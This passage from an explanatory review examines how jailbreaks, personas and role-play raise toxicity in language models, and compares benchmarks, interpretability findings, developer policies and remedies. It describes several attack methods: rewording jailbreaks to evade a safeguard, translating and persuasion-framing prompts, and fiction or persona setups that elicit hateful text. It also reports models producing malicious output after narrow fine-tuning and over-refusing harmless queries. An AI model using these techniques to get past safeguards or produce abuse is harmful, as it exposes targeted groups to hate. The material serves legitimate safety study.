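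The same jailbreaks soon became less effective. Across all 13 subjects, their average success rate on GPT-3.5 was 68.5% for the March 2023 version, 67.1% for June and 10.3% for November. The rate for questions without a jailbreak stayed at about 41%, so the model had not become stricter in general. The November version refused even harmless questions, such as a simple sum, when they came with one of the old jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves. The safeguard was fairly easy to evade, as small changes to the wording raised the most effective jailbreak's success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%.

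A low success rate for old jailbreaks may therefore show only that a developer has seen them before. Old jailbreaks are still useful for checking whether a known vulnerability is still fixed, but they are much less useful for predicting how a model will respond to new ones.

### The AILuminate benchmark

MLCommons, an industry association that runs shared benchmarks for AI, published a draft jailbreak test in October 2025. For the test, Goel and colleagues gave 39 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 1,200 hazardous prompts in 12 categories, including hate. They then applied each attack tactic to every prompt. The tactics included role-play, misdirection and translation, but not attacks that rely on automated optimisation. The report doesn't name the models or the specific tactics.

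A language model judged whether each reply violated the benchmark's safety standard. It flagged 11.1% of replies to the hate prompts without an attack and 36.8% with one. Hate had the fewest violations of any category without an attack, but the largest increase, at almost 26 percentage points. Across all categories, the share of flagged replies rose from 20.1% to 39.9%.

But the judge made a lot of mistakes, and they may account for much of the rise. Goel and colleagues checked it against human labels for 921 items, to which they had applied all the attack techniques. It missed 17.1% of real violations and wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable replies. If v is the true share of violations under attack, the share that this judge flags should be

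0.829v + 0.297(1 − v)

Setting this equal to the reported 36.8% gives a v of about 13%. At baseline, the judge flagged only 11.1% of all replies, so it must have wrongly flagged far fewer than 29.7% of the acceptable replies to plain prompts. Depending on its exact false-alarm rate on those prompts, the true baseline could be anywhere from zero to about 13%, so the true rise could be anywhere from about 13 points to none.

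This calculation is rough, because the error rates cover all 12 categories and the judge may have done better on hate. Even so, it suggests that the 26-point rise is weak evidence. All 39 models did worse under attack, but a judge that over-flags replies to jailbreaks would also make every model look worse. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the judge was not accurate enough for a finished benchmark, but argue that its signal was stable enough to grade models.

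The average also depends on which tactics the benchmark includes. Each tactic has equal weight, but the two strongest had a large effect and the weakest had almost none. Adding more weak tactics would make every model look safer without changing the models. All but one of the tactics also improved at least one model's score, possibly because the model recognised the attack or was too confused to give a harmful answer.

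*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the full release, reports a much smaller effect than the draft. Across all categories, attacks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%, a rise of 7.57 points compared with 19.8 in the draft. This difference can be read as progress in the models only if both releases used the same systems, attacks and judge. Some results in the full release showed no rise, or a fall, under attack. MLCommons plans to investigate these results in the next version with a better judge and more human labels.

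### Persuasion and translation

*IndicSafeEval* tests persuasion and translation together as jailbreaks. GPT-5.1 rewrote 300 of Shen and colleagues' questions, 30 of them about hate speech, once with each of six persuasive techniques. Google Translate then turned the results into 7,200 prompts in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, 720 of them about hate speech. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each reply from 1, for a clear refusal, to 5, for full compliance with the harmful request. Ratings of 4 and 5 counted as successful jailbreaks.

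Three of the five models also received the original questions without persuasion. The table shows average success rates for hate speech, calculated from the detailed results.

| Model | English, plain | English, persuasive | Indian languages, plain | Indian languages, persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 4B** | 6.7% | 57.8% | 23.3% | 51.7% |
| **Qwen3 8B** | 26.7% | 55.0% | 20.0% | 61.3% |
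| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 3.3% | 42.8% | 37.5% | 55.6% |

Persuasion raised the rate for every model, by between 18 and 41 points in the Indian languages. For Llama, translation alone had nearly as large an effect as persuasion did in English. Without persuasion, Llama complied with one of the 30 questions in English, but with between 6 and 15 of them in each of the Indian languages. An Indian user could therefore get hateful output from Llama by asking in their own language, without intending to jailbreak it. Translation made no such difference for Qwen.

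The baselines are small, with 30 replies per language. In one exception to the pattern, Gemma complied less often with persuasive hate prompts in Punjabi (46%) than with plain ones (57%). The researchers suspect that low rates in some languages reflect poor command of the language more than good safety training. When they made a model reply in English to Punjabi prompts about illegal activity, the success rate rose from 69% to 82%. Similarly, Llama-3-Nanda, trained mainly on Hindi and English, complied with 52% of the persuasive hate prompts in Hindi but only 11% in Bengali.

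This judge was more accurate than the one in the AILuminate draft. In a sample of 400 replies on all subjects, human annotators counted 67% as successful jailbreaks and the judge counted 73%. An error of that size is too small to explain most of the rises in the table. But the judge's rating scale does not measure tone.

Hate speech was the hardest of the ten subjects to jailbreak in four of the five models. When prompts used persuasion, Gemma complied with 52% of those about hate speech and 86% of those about political lobbying. The researchers attribute the difficulty to clearer definitions of hate speech and better-established guidelines on toxicity. Part of the gap between the two subjects existed without a jailbreak, since Gemma complied with almost every plain request about lobbying.

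### What is known about current models

These studies don't give a rate for the commercial chatbots most people use in late 2026. The commercial models that Shen and colleagues tested are three years old, the AILuminate draft covers unnamed open-weight models, and the *IndicSafeEval* results on hate come from models with 24 billion parameters or fewer. *IndicSafeEval* also tested two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but only on questions about physical harm. Both complied with about 46% of the persuasive prompts.

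The evidence on jailbreaks that elicit dangerous instructions is better. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated an attacker's cost of finding a reliable jailbreak for four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and that the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300, and jailbreaking Grok in its weakest area cost $24.

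The attacks sought help with chemical, biological and cyber weapons, so the ranking may not hold for hateful or abusive language. Developers have reason to guard most heavily against requests for weapons, and OpenAI's rules are stricter about bombs than about rudeness. How hard it is to jailbreak Grok may not matter, since users got racist abuse from it in March 2026 just by asking for vulgar comments.

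Developers' own reports could fill this gap if they included the relevant tests. Kini and colleagues checked what the technical reports covered for eight models or groups of models. They list safety and bias tests for OpenAI's o1, for GPT-4 and GPT-5 together, and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but no toxicity tests for any of the eight. However, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did give a toxicity rate of 0.73% on RealToxicityPrompts. The list omits Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and it does not cover persona tests.

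A report without a toxicity test may still cover hateful content if its safety tests include hateful requests, as MLCommons's tests do. But a safety score that combines hate with weapons and fraud can't show how a model handles any one of them. Even a separate score for hate would usually measure whether the model complies with hateful requests, so it would miss a model that answers an ordinary question about joint pain with obscenities.

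Cisco recommends that developers publish success rates for each family of attacks whenever they release a model. To cover toxicity, developers would also need to publish separate rates for hate and harassment, with and without the attack. Most of the extra work would be scoring the replies. A developer that already saves the replies from its jailbreak tests could run a toxicity scorer over them, then repeat the test with the same jailbreaks attached to harmless questions.

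## Why a role or an instruction changes the output

A few lines of framing can make a normally civil model produce abusive text, and researchers have explained this in several ways. The model may be following an instruction, or it may be imitating a character from its training text. Some researchers have also looked inside models for a state associated with such characters. These explanations are compatible, since a model can follow an instruction to imitate somebody, but they predict different results in some experiments.

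### Obedience

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to a conflict between training goals, which it calls "competing objectives". Developers train a chat model to predict ordinary text, to follow instructions, and to refuse harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but a prompt can be worded so that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or by writing something very unlikely in ordinary text.

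They think the cause is what the training rewards, so a larger model would have the same problem. The training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, roughly maximises

reward from human ratings − β × (distance from the earlier model) + γ × (accuracy at predicting ordinary text)

where β and γ set the weight of the last two terms. Those terms keep the model fluent, but they also limit how far the ratings can push it away from its old habits.

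The team tested this idea by trying 30 attacks on 32 harmful requests and labelling the replies by hand. One attack set wording rules that made a refusal awkward to phrase, and GPT-4 complied with 25% of the requests. When the team reversed the rules but kept the form of the message, GPT-4 complied with none. The content of the rules evidently mattered, not just the presence of extra text around the request.

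Even if obedience is the cause, a more capable model need not be more toxic under a hostile prompt, because it can be better both at following a hostile instruction and at recognising a request it should decline. *DecodingTrust* found GPT-4 more toxic than GPT-3.5 under a hostile prompt. But when Wei and colleagues put a hostile character in the system prompt, GPT-3.5 complied with 88% of the harmful requests and GPT-4 with 53%. *DecodingTrust* measured the toxicity of completed sentences, while Wei and colleagues measured compliance with forbidden requests, which OpenAI had trained GPT-4 much harder to refuse.

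Another result in the same experiment supports the account more directly. GPT-4 complied with 53% of the requests when the hostile character was in the system prompt, but with none when the character was in the user's message. Obedience would predict this difference if the model gives more weight to the system prompt, but imitation alone would not, because the character is the same in both places. The test used only 32 requests and one character, on a model that is more than three years old.

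Wei and colleagues describe a second weakness, "mismatched generalization", in which a model's abilities extend to inputs its safety training did not cover. This fits the finding that Llama 3.1 8B complied with far more plain hateful requests in Indian languages than in English. Mismatched generalization doesn't explain why a role would make a model rude in a language the safety training covered well.

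Obedience also doesn't fully explain why a persona changes the output. An instruction to speak like Muhammad Ali includes no request for insults, so a model that follows it must also draw on information about how Ali talked.

### Imitation

A tuned model keeps much of the base model's tendency to match the text that came before. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* reports that models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 often mirrored the tone of toxic prompts, with toxicity probabilities above 98%, even though they had not been given a persona or told to be offensive. On this account, a persona works the same way as a toxic opening, by changing what kind of text the model is likely to produce next.

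Deshpande and colleagues looked for evidence of this in their ChatGPT experiment. They asked a model for the probabilities that each persona was "good" and "bad", then compared the probability of "bad" with the persona's average toxicity. The correlation was 0.7, so the probability of "bad" statistically accounts for about half (0.7² = 0.49) of the variation in toxicity between personas.

That is what one would expect if ChatGPT were writing as it thinks bad people talk, but the evidence is weaker than it looks:

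- ChatGPT often declined to judge the personas, so the estimates came from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. They show what a related model associated with each name.
- Seven of the 90 personas were descriptions such as "a bad person", which are bad by definition and were extremely toxic. If the calculation included them, this small cluster could have raised the correlation a good deal.
- Badness is different from rudeness. Ali's persona made ChatGPT about three times as toxic, and one reply in his voice mocked a whole profession as screen-staring fools who couldn't handle a real job. A model could produce that by imitating his boasts without rating him a bad man.
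- Obedience predicts the correlation too, since telling a model to speak like a nasty person is close to telling it to be nasty.

A better test would have the same model rate how rudely each person spoke, as well as how bad they were. If the model is imitating speech, the rudeness ratings should predict toxicity better than the badness ratings. The flattering personality described earlier fits this explanation, since it lowered toxicity even though few people would call it good.

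Models also play villains less faithfully than good characters. In *Too Good to be Bad*, researchers had models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and a judge model deducted points for lapses in character. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the second level, good people with flaws, and the third, selfish people. Models often replaced subtle malice with superficial aggression, so a manipulative character may come out ruder than a faithful imitation would. The researchers attribute the drop to safety training, though villains may also be harder to write.

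The effect of a persona can also fade over a long dialogue. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with a persona at first answered more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones than models without a persona. As the dialogue went on, their handling of harmful requests moved back towards the baseline. If the models only imitated the preceding text, the persona should have grown stronger, because each reply in character gave them more to imitate.

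### How to find a direction in a model

As a model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A direction is a pattern in those numbers. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic developed a way to find directions for character traits in *Persona Vectors* (2025), using them to detect changes in a model's character during training and to control traits such as sycophancy. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, set out the method, which works as follows for rudeness:

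1. Write one prompt that calls for rude replies and one that calls for polite replies, and have the model answer the same questions under both.
2. Have a judge model score the replies, and discard any that are incoherent or fail to show the intended trait.
3. Average the activations at one layer over the rude replies, do the same for the polite ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the direction.
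4. Remove both prompts and add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model answers new, neutral questions. This is called steering. If the replies become ruder, the direction affects behaviour.

Suppose a layer output only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) in rude replies and (1, 2) in polite ones. The direction would be the rude average minus the polite one, (2, −1). Adding half of it to the polite average gives (2, 1.5), which is halfway to the rude average.

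The last step is necessary because a direction can distinguish rude text from polite text without making the model write either. Experimenters also steer with random directions to check whether any disturbance to the model would have the same effect.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used this method on OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. They found usable directions for traits including "evil" and "impolite" after only 0.22% of the initial training on text. Directions from early snapshots also worked in the finished chat model, although the earliest pointed only roughly the same way as the final ones (a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction). The model could therefore represent nasty characters long before anyone trained it to follow instructions, which supports the imitation account.

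Training on example replies reduced the effect of steering the model towards impoliteness, but the effect of steering it towards evil fell only at the stage where the model learned from pairs of better and worse replies. So a developer can't assume that training a model to be polite has also made it less malicious, or the reverse.

### The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

OpenAI researchers found a similar direction while studying why GPT-4o, after they trained it on bad advice in a narrow field such as car maintenance, gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few active "features" from a very large set, each with its own direction. Their set had 2.1 million features, and the researchers didn't have to decide beforehand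 which traits to look for.

The researchers compared the features before and after the bad training and took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then steered GPT-4o with each one and narrowed them to the ten that most affected its behaviour. They named the strongest the "toxic persona" feature. In web text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and decreasing it suppressed the malicious answers of the versions given the bad training. Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm, and one was active on scathing reviews.

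The same feature is also more active on prompts that assign a transgressive persona. The OpenAI team measured its peak activity on 15,000 prompts from Shen and colleagues' jailbreak collection and 15,000 harmless instructions, and had another model pick out the jailbreaks that assigned such a persona. A randomly chosen persona jailbreak had a 96% chance of activating the feature more strongly than a random harmless instruction, and a 93% chance of activating it more strongly than another random prompt from the jailbreak collection. Shen and colleagues had identified only 1,405 jailbreaks, so many of those other prompts were probably ordinary ones, which would make the second comparison easier than one against only jailbreaks.

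This is good evidence that GPT-4o represents such personas in a distinctive way, but weaker evidence that the feature causes the abuse, because a feature could activate on a description of a nasty character even if the model then produced no abuse. A stronger test would give the model a persona prompt, suppress the feature, and measure how much the toxicity fell.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62% of replies misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Misaligned replies were malicious or unethical, but not necessarily rude. Only about a fifth of the selected features worked, but randomly chosen features almost never did.

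They also searched a million web documents for text that activated the effective features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on those documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Models may learn villainous characters from such text, but the text alone is apparently not enough to make them answer users as those characters would.

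A model that behaves badly because of its training may also differ from one prompted to play a toxic persona. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, report that persona-style jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning involve overlapping internal representations, but they tested the jailbreaks on models they had already fine-tuned to be evil. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares prompted and fine-tuned models using a questionnaire on moral values. Models prompted with eight toxic personas scored low on care and fairness, and often high on loyalty or authority. None of the personas reproduced the answers of models misaligned by training on insecure code. Findings about models misaligned by fine-tuning therefore need to be checked on prompted models.

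### Drift from the default character

The directions described so far correspond to particular traits or characters. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes one that measures how far a model has moved from its usual helpful persona. To find this direction, the researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, with 1,200 replies for each, and subtracted the average activations of the roles from those of the default assistant. Roles such as consultant and reviewer were close to the assistant end, and ghost and bard were at the other.

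The result is relevant to toxicity because, in Llama, the traits least like the default included edgy, petty and sarcastic. Some of the characters a model can take on when it leaves its usual one are abusive, though not all are.

The team tested the axis with 1,100 prompts that assigned a persona likely to grant a harmful request. Depending on the model, 65% to 89% of replies were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models received the question alone. Steering the models towards the assistant end of the axis lowered the rate considerably, usually because they gave harmless advice rather than because they refused.

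Models also moved away from their default without a jailbreak. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they did so when users disclosed emotional troubles or pressed them about the nature of AI, but stayed near it when helping with code or writing. The content of the user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in a model's position. None of the four kinds of conversation involved an abusive user, so the experiment does not show whether insults have the same effect.

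How far a role moves a model from its default only partly predicts the model's behaviour. Qwen moved about equally far when it played an angel and a demon, but gave more harmful answers as the demon. Across all the roles, the correlation between position on the axis and the rate of harmful answers to a later question was between 0.39 and 0.52.

Lu and colleagues then limited the drift directly. If h is the list of activations, v the axis and τ the lowest position allowed, they replaced h with

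h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

The product h·v gives the model's position on the axis. The formula raises this position to τ if it is lower and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Applying the formula to several layers at once in Qwen and Llama cut harmful replies to the persona prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The prompts were unchanged, so the drift itself must have caused much of the harm. The team did not measure toxicity, and they chose the layers and τ partly by how well they reduced harmful replies to such prompts, so the reduction may be smaller on new ones.

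### Prompted and trained personas

If a persona is only a thin layer of instructions, training a model on the character should change it more deeply than a prompt does. To test this, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Personascope*, used several methods to make GPT-4.1 speak as Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. They gave the model two scores from 0 to 1. The first measures how firmly it claims to be Voldemort, including when asked to step out of the role, and the second measures how far its answers shift towards harm.

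| How GPT-4.1 received the persona | Depth of identity | Shift towards harm |
|---|---|---|
| **System prompt, with an instruction to answer in character** | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| **System prompt, name only** | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| **Fine-tuning** | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| **32 examples in the conversation** | 0.48 | 0.09 |

The two-sentence system prompt produced a deeper persona than fine-tuning did. A reader on the forum LessWrong doubted this, citing an earlier paper in which prompting and fine-tuning gave very different results on adversarial prompts, which are written to break a character. The reader wondered whether model size was the reason, since a model with 70 billion parameters may follow a system prompt much better than one with 8 billion.

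The objection is reasonable. Berczi and colleagues challenged the persona, but with a fixed set of questions that may be easier to withstand than a determined attack. They fine-tuned only one model, on two characters, and a different training set might have produced a deeper persona. The result held when the prompt was reworded and when a second judge was used. It also depends on the model. With a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96 for depth and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.35, and Claude usually kept its assistant character without refusing the question. Running the same test on small and large versions of one model would help show whether size matters.

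The second row of the table may be the most useful for explaining toxicity. With the name alone, GPT-4.1 called itself Voldemort, but adding an instruction to answer in character more than tripled the shift in its behaviour. Three rewordings with a similar instruction scored between 0.56 and 0.66. The model seems able to imitate Voldemort but to do so mainly when instructed, which would make obedience and imitation two parts of one process. This evidence comes from a single character, and the score covers harmful advice and attitudes, not rude language.

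### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about some simple experiments.

| Experiment | If the model is mainly obeying | If it is mainly imitating |
|---|---|---|
| **Give only the name of someone known for rudeness, then make a neutral request** | Little change, since nothing calls for rudeness | Ruder replies |
| **Assign a rude character, but ask for courtesy** | Polite replies | Some rudeness remains |
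| **Assign a wicked character known for good manners, and ask for insults** | Insults | Polite malice |
| **Move the persona from the system prompt to the user's message** | A weaker effect | Much the same effect |

The evidence on neutral requests is incomplete. Personas do raise toxicity when nobody asks for abuse, as the disagreeable personality did on encyclopaedia sentences, but a model could treat that personality's description as an instruction to be harsh. Deshpande and colleagues also made neutral requests with famous names, but their average combines the famous people with descriptions such as "a nasty person", and they give no matching figure for ChatGPT without a persona. Their test would be the first experiment in the table if they separated the names from the descriptions and added that baseline.

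A persona seems to change how a model internally evaluates tasks, beyond adding an instruction. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction in Gemma 3 27B's activations that predicts which of two tasks the model will choose. On this measure, 500 harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than 500 similar harmless ones by default, but 1.15 points higher with an evil persona. A comparison model that represented only the text of the same conversations did not show this reversal, so the wording alone doesn't easily explain it.

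Gilg and colleagues consider whether the model might mark harmful tasks simply because its instructions favour them. They found that steering along the direction could make the model choose a task that conflicted with its persona prompt, so the direction doesn't simply record what the prompt favours. Whether it influences rudeness is unknown, because the experiment measured choices between tasks and not the tone of the replies.

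## Deciding what to allow and lowering the rate

A toxicity scorer can rate an insult that a novelist requested for a villain the same as one that a chatbot aimed at a customer. A developer therefore has to decide which toxic replies are failures before trying to lower the rate. Otherwise, the quickest way to lower it may be to stop the model from writing convincing villains.

### Is a villain's insult a failure?

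On one view, a model that writes abusive dialogue for a requested villain is working as it should. Novels, films and games need bullies and bigots, and few readers blame an author for a character's insults. The person who sees the reply asked for it, so it doesn't drive anyone out of a discussion. Refusing also has drawbacks, because the writer gets a feeble character or moves to a model with fewer safeguards. *Too Good to be Bad* extends the argument to education and the social sciences. For example, a trainee teacher would learn little about handling a bully from a simulated pupil who is never cruel.

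The other view is that abuse of a real group or person does harm no matter who asked for it, because people can share the text outside the conversation. A racist speech written for a character reads the same when somebody posts it without the story. What Grok wrote about Hillsborough could hurt the families of those who died, who had not asked for it. Fiction is also a common pretext, so if a developer exempts it from the rules, anyone can get round them by adding a sentence of story. In the *PersonaHate* experiment, a persona and a fictional setting were usually enough to make GPT-4o-mini write hateful text that it refused to write when asked directly.

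These views mostly agree about invented targets. When an orc insults an elf, nobody outside the story belongs to the insulted group. The views conflict over realistic fiction, such as a novel about a racist police officer, where the dialogue has to demean real people to be believable. The developer then has to weigh the value of helping a novelist against the chance that the user isn't writing a novel. Developers can't tell from chat logs how often users only claim to be writing fiction, because the logs don't record what users do with the text afterwards.

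### What the developers' rules allow

In OpenAI's *Model Spec*, what the model may say depends mainly on the target. The rule against hateful content bans slurs, insults and demeaning language about protected groups. It has "root" authority, the highest of five levels, so neither a developer nor a user can switch it off. The rule against abusing individuals has only user-level authority, so a user can ask for abuse as long as the reply breaks no other rule. In the document's examples, the model should roast a short, balding professor who asks for it, but should refuse to help a pupil taunt a schoolmate for being gay.

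Those two examples leave a gap. The professor is the target of the jokes, and the taunts are about sexuality. If the pupil wanted taunts about the schoolmate's height, the rule on protected groups would not apply, and the rule on abuse doesn't require the target to be the person asking. Other rules, such as the one against helping with illegal conduct, would cover some of these requests but probably not all.

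The rules are also unclear about fiction. OpenAI allows depictions of hateful content in critical, analytical or educational contexts, but does not mention artistic ones, as it does in its rule on erotica and gore. A racist character's dialogue is therefore acceptable if it counts as critical depiction, which is easier to show with a whole novel than with a two-line request. Another rule lets the model translate, summarise or correct offensive text that the user supplies, provided it adds nothing objectionable, so a novelist could apparently have the model fix the grammar of a racist speech that it would decline to write.

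This wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 but don't mention any change to the rules on hate or abuse. The December update added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which say ChatGPT should refuse to join violent or sexualised immersive role-play. ChatGPT may therefore play some villains for adults that it should refuse to play for teenagers.

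Anthropic relies more on judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It generally favours good values over strict rules, which it reserves for cases where mistakes would be very serious or people would exploit any flexibility. It also treats excessive caution as a real risk. One reason it gives for favouring values is that training a model on a narrow rule can affect its behaviour much more widely. It suggests that a model trained always to recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions might come to put protecting itself ahead of helping the user. Training a model to refuse to play any villain could have a similar effect, though that example is not from the document.

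Askell and colleagues accept that judgment is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate. In toxicity testing, for example, a tester can check replies against OpenAI's ban on demeaning protected groups, but two careful testers might disagree about whether a model showed good judgment in writing a bigot's speech.

OpenAI and Anthropic each have at least one limit that applies to fiction. OpenAI bans sexual content involving minors in every context, including stories. In the published system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic allows factual discussion of virtually any topic but also applies child-safety restrictions to creative writing. So the disagreement is partly about whether abuse of a racial or religious group is serious enough to restrict in fiction too.

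xAI has set much of Grok's tone through its published system prompt, which it rewrote several times in July 2025. Such instructions are quick to correct but also easy to break by accident, as Grok's antisemitic posts showed.

### How well models play villains

If safety training damages legitimate fiction, that is a reason to allow more. The main evidence comes from *Too Good to be Bad*, which used scenes from novels. The researchers told each model that it was an expert actor and gave it a character profile and a scene. A judge model then listed the lapses in character, rated each from 1 to 5 for severity, and produced a score:

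5 − 0.5 × (sum of ratings) − 0.1 × (worst rating) + 0.15 × (number of turns)

The last term compensates for longer performances having more room for mistakes. On this scale, the main drop was from 3.14 for good people with flaws to 2.71 for egoists. Having the models reason before answering didn't help with villains, whose average was 2.59 without reasoning and 2.57 with it.

Hypocritical, deceitful and selfish villains were harder to play than cruel ones, with average penalties of about 3.5 compared with 3.3, so open aggression was not the main difficulty. Francis Begbie from *Trainspotting*, whose listed traits include violent, impulsive and irritable, was one of the easiest villains. His penalty was 1.29, compared with 3.88 for the hardest character.

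In one scene, two scheming rulers from a fantasy story try to outwit each other. Claude Opus 4.1 turned it into a shouting match with insults and physical threats, while GLM-4.6, which scored highest on playing villains, kept the rulers scheming. A toxicity scorer would probably have rated Claude's version more toxic, though it was the worse portrayal. Toxicity scores therefore can't replace a test of role-play quality, and making a villain less rude won't necessarily make the portrayal worse.

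The evidence that safety training causes the problem is weaker. The researchers compared finished models and did not test any model before and after its safety training. They point out that Claude models did poorly despite their reputation for strict safety training, with Opus 4.1 ranking 16th out of 18. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max ranked below it, and Grok 4 scored almost the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2.54 and 2.56), even though Grok has a looser public record.

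The results for individual traits don't fit the explanation neatly either. Loyal characters had higher penalties than manipulative ones at every moral level that included both, and no safety rule discourages loyalty. Complex characters may be hard to play, or hard for a language model to judge. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so a developer should test its current model before blaming safety training for playing villains poorly.

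### Comparing the remedies

Researchers have tested several ways to lower toxicity, but on different models and with different measures, so their results do not give a ranking.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Protective system prompt** | Average score about 4 points lower out of 100 | Cheap, but some models barely responded |
| **Agreeable personality** | Average score on provocative openings more than halved in three models | Conflicts with any hostile character |
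| **Second model that reviews drafts** | Median score of 0.1 to 0.3 on requests whose replies had mostly scored 0.6 to 0.8 | Several extra model calls for each reply |
| **Output classifier** | Depends on the classifier and threshold | Blocks some harmless text and misses polite prejudice |
| **Instruction tuning** | Harmless sentences with a toxic completion: 26–31% for GPT-3, about 1% or less for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Expensive, and hostile instructions reversed it |
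| **Changing word probabilities** | Toxic outputs down from 4.2% to 0% in GPT-2 | About ten times slower |
| **Limit on activations** | Nearly 60% fewer harmful replies to persona prompts | Needs access to the model's internals |

A developer can't make full use of protective system prompts or limits on activations when a hostile character is part of the product. A system prompt that assigns a spiteful villain and also demands courtesy contradicts itself. The prompt could instead forbid abuse of real people and groups while allowing insults between characters, but the protective prompts tested so far were general bans on toxic content. Limiting activations may also conflict with the role, because it keeps the model close to its usual assistant character.

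### A second model as reviewer

In *Evaluating Prompt-Driven Chinese Large Language Models* (2025), the first version of the Chinese persona study described earlier, Liu, Feng and colleagues tested whether another model could make Qwen's persona replies less toxic. They took the 1,000 outputs with the highest Perspective scores from roughly 390,000 and sent Qwen the same combinations of persona, request and social group again.

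This time an evaluator model checked whether each draft addressed the request without harmful content and avoided offensive material. It released drafts that passed. For those that failed, it suggested improvements and Qwen wrote another version, with at most three revisions. Liu and colleagues ran the test once with a second copy of Qwen-Turbo as evaluator and once with Baidu's ERNIE-Character-8K, in case Qwen missed problems in its own output.

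The original replies mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The median score fell to between 0.1 and 0.3 with either evaluator, and it was lower with ERNIE. When Qwen reviewed its own replies, most went through all three revisions, while the number of revisions varied more with ERNIE.

But the experiment had no control in which Qwen answered the same requests again without a reviewer. Selecting the most toxic outputs almost guarantees that the next attempt will score lower. Suppose that replies to one request are equally likely to score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. If a researcher picks a reply that scored 0.8 and asks again, the new score will be 0.5 on average, even without a reviewer.

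Selection could explain a substantial part of the fall, and perhaps most of it. Across all groups and wordings, Qwen's average score as "a nasty person" was only 0.32, even though Liu and colleagues kept the highest-scoring of three replies. The 1,000 selected combinations were probably more provocative than average, though, so a plain rerun might have scored above 0.32.

The comparison between evaluators is more informative, because both runs started from the same 1,000 requests. It supports using ERNIE to review Qwen's replies, but doesn't show that a different model is a better reviewer in general. ERNIE may just be stricter or give clearer advice. A further experiment could test this by using ERNIE to write the replies and each model to review them. If a different model is generally the better reviewer, Qwen should then do better than ERNIE.

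The number of revisions also casts doubt on the blind-spot theory. An evaluator that missed toxicity would approve drafts early, but Qwen usually kept returning them for revision. It may have been poor at suggesting useful changes or at recognising when a reply was already acceptable.

A reply that needs all three revisions takes four drafts and at least three reviews, so at least seven model calls instead of one. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether Qwen stayed in character. The evaluator's instructions conflicted with personas such as "a nasty person", so some of the improvement may have come from Qwen dropping the role or refusing. That would suit a customer-service chatbot but not a novelist's writing tool, which has to be able to write unpleasant characters.

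### Changing the probability of each word

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* re-tested DExperts, a method from 2021 that intervenes as a model chooses each token. It uses two extra models, one trained on non-toxic comments (the expert) and one trained on toxic comments (the anti-expert). For each possible next token, the software calculates

base probability × (expert probability ÷ anti-expert probability)^α

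and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number α sets the strength of the effect. The researchers used 1.5, having reduced it from 2 to make the text more natural.

Suppose a model gives a rude word a probability of 40% and a polite one 60%. The expert gives the rude word 10% and the anti-expert gives it 40%. The rude word's new weight is 0.4 × (0.1 ÷ 0.4)^1.5, or 0.05. The polite word's is 0.6 × (0.9 ÷ 0.6)^1.5, or about 1.10. After rescaling, the rude word's probability is about 4%.

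The replication used GPT-2 Small, a base model with 117 million parameters. Without DExperts, 4.2% of the model's outputs scored 0.5 or more on Perspective. With DExperts, none did. On openings from ToxiGen, which express prejudice without slurs, 1.5% of outputs still scored that high with DExperts. The researchers attribute these failures to the anti-expert's training on mostly explicit abuse. A sentence that presents a stereotype as a statistic may contain no word that the anti-expert strongly favours.

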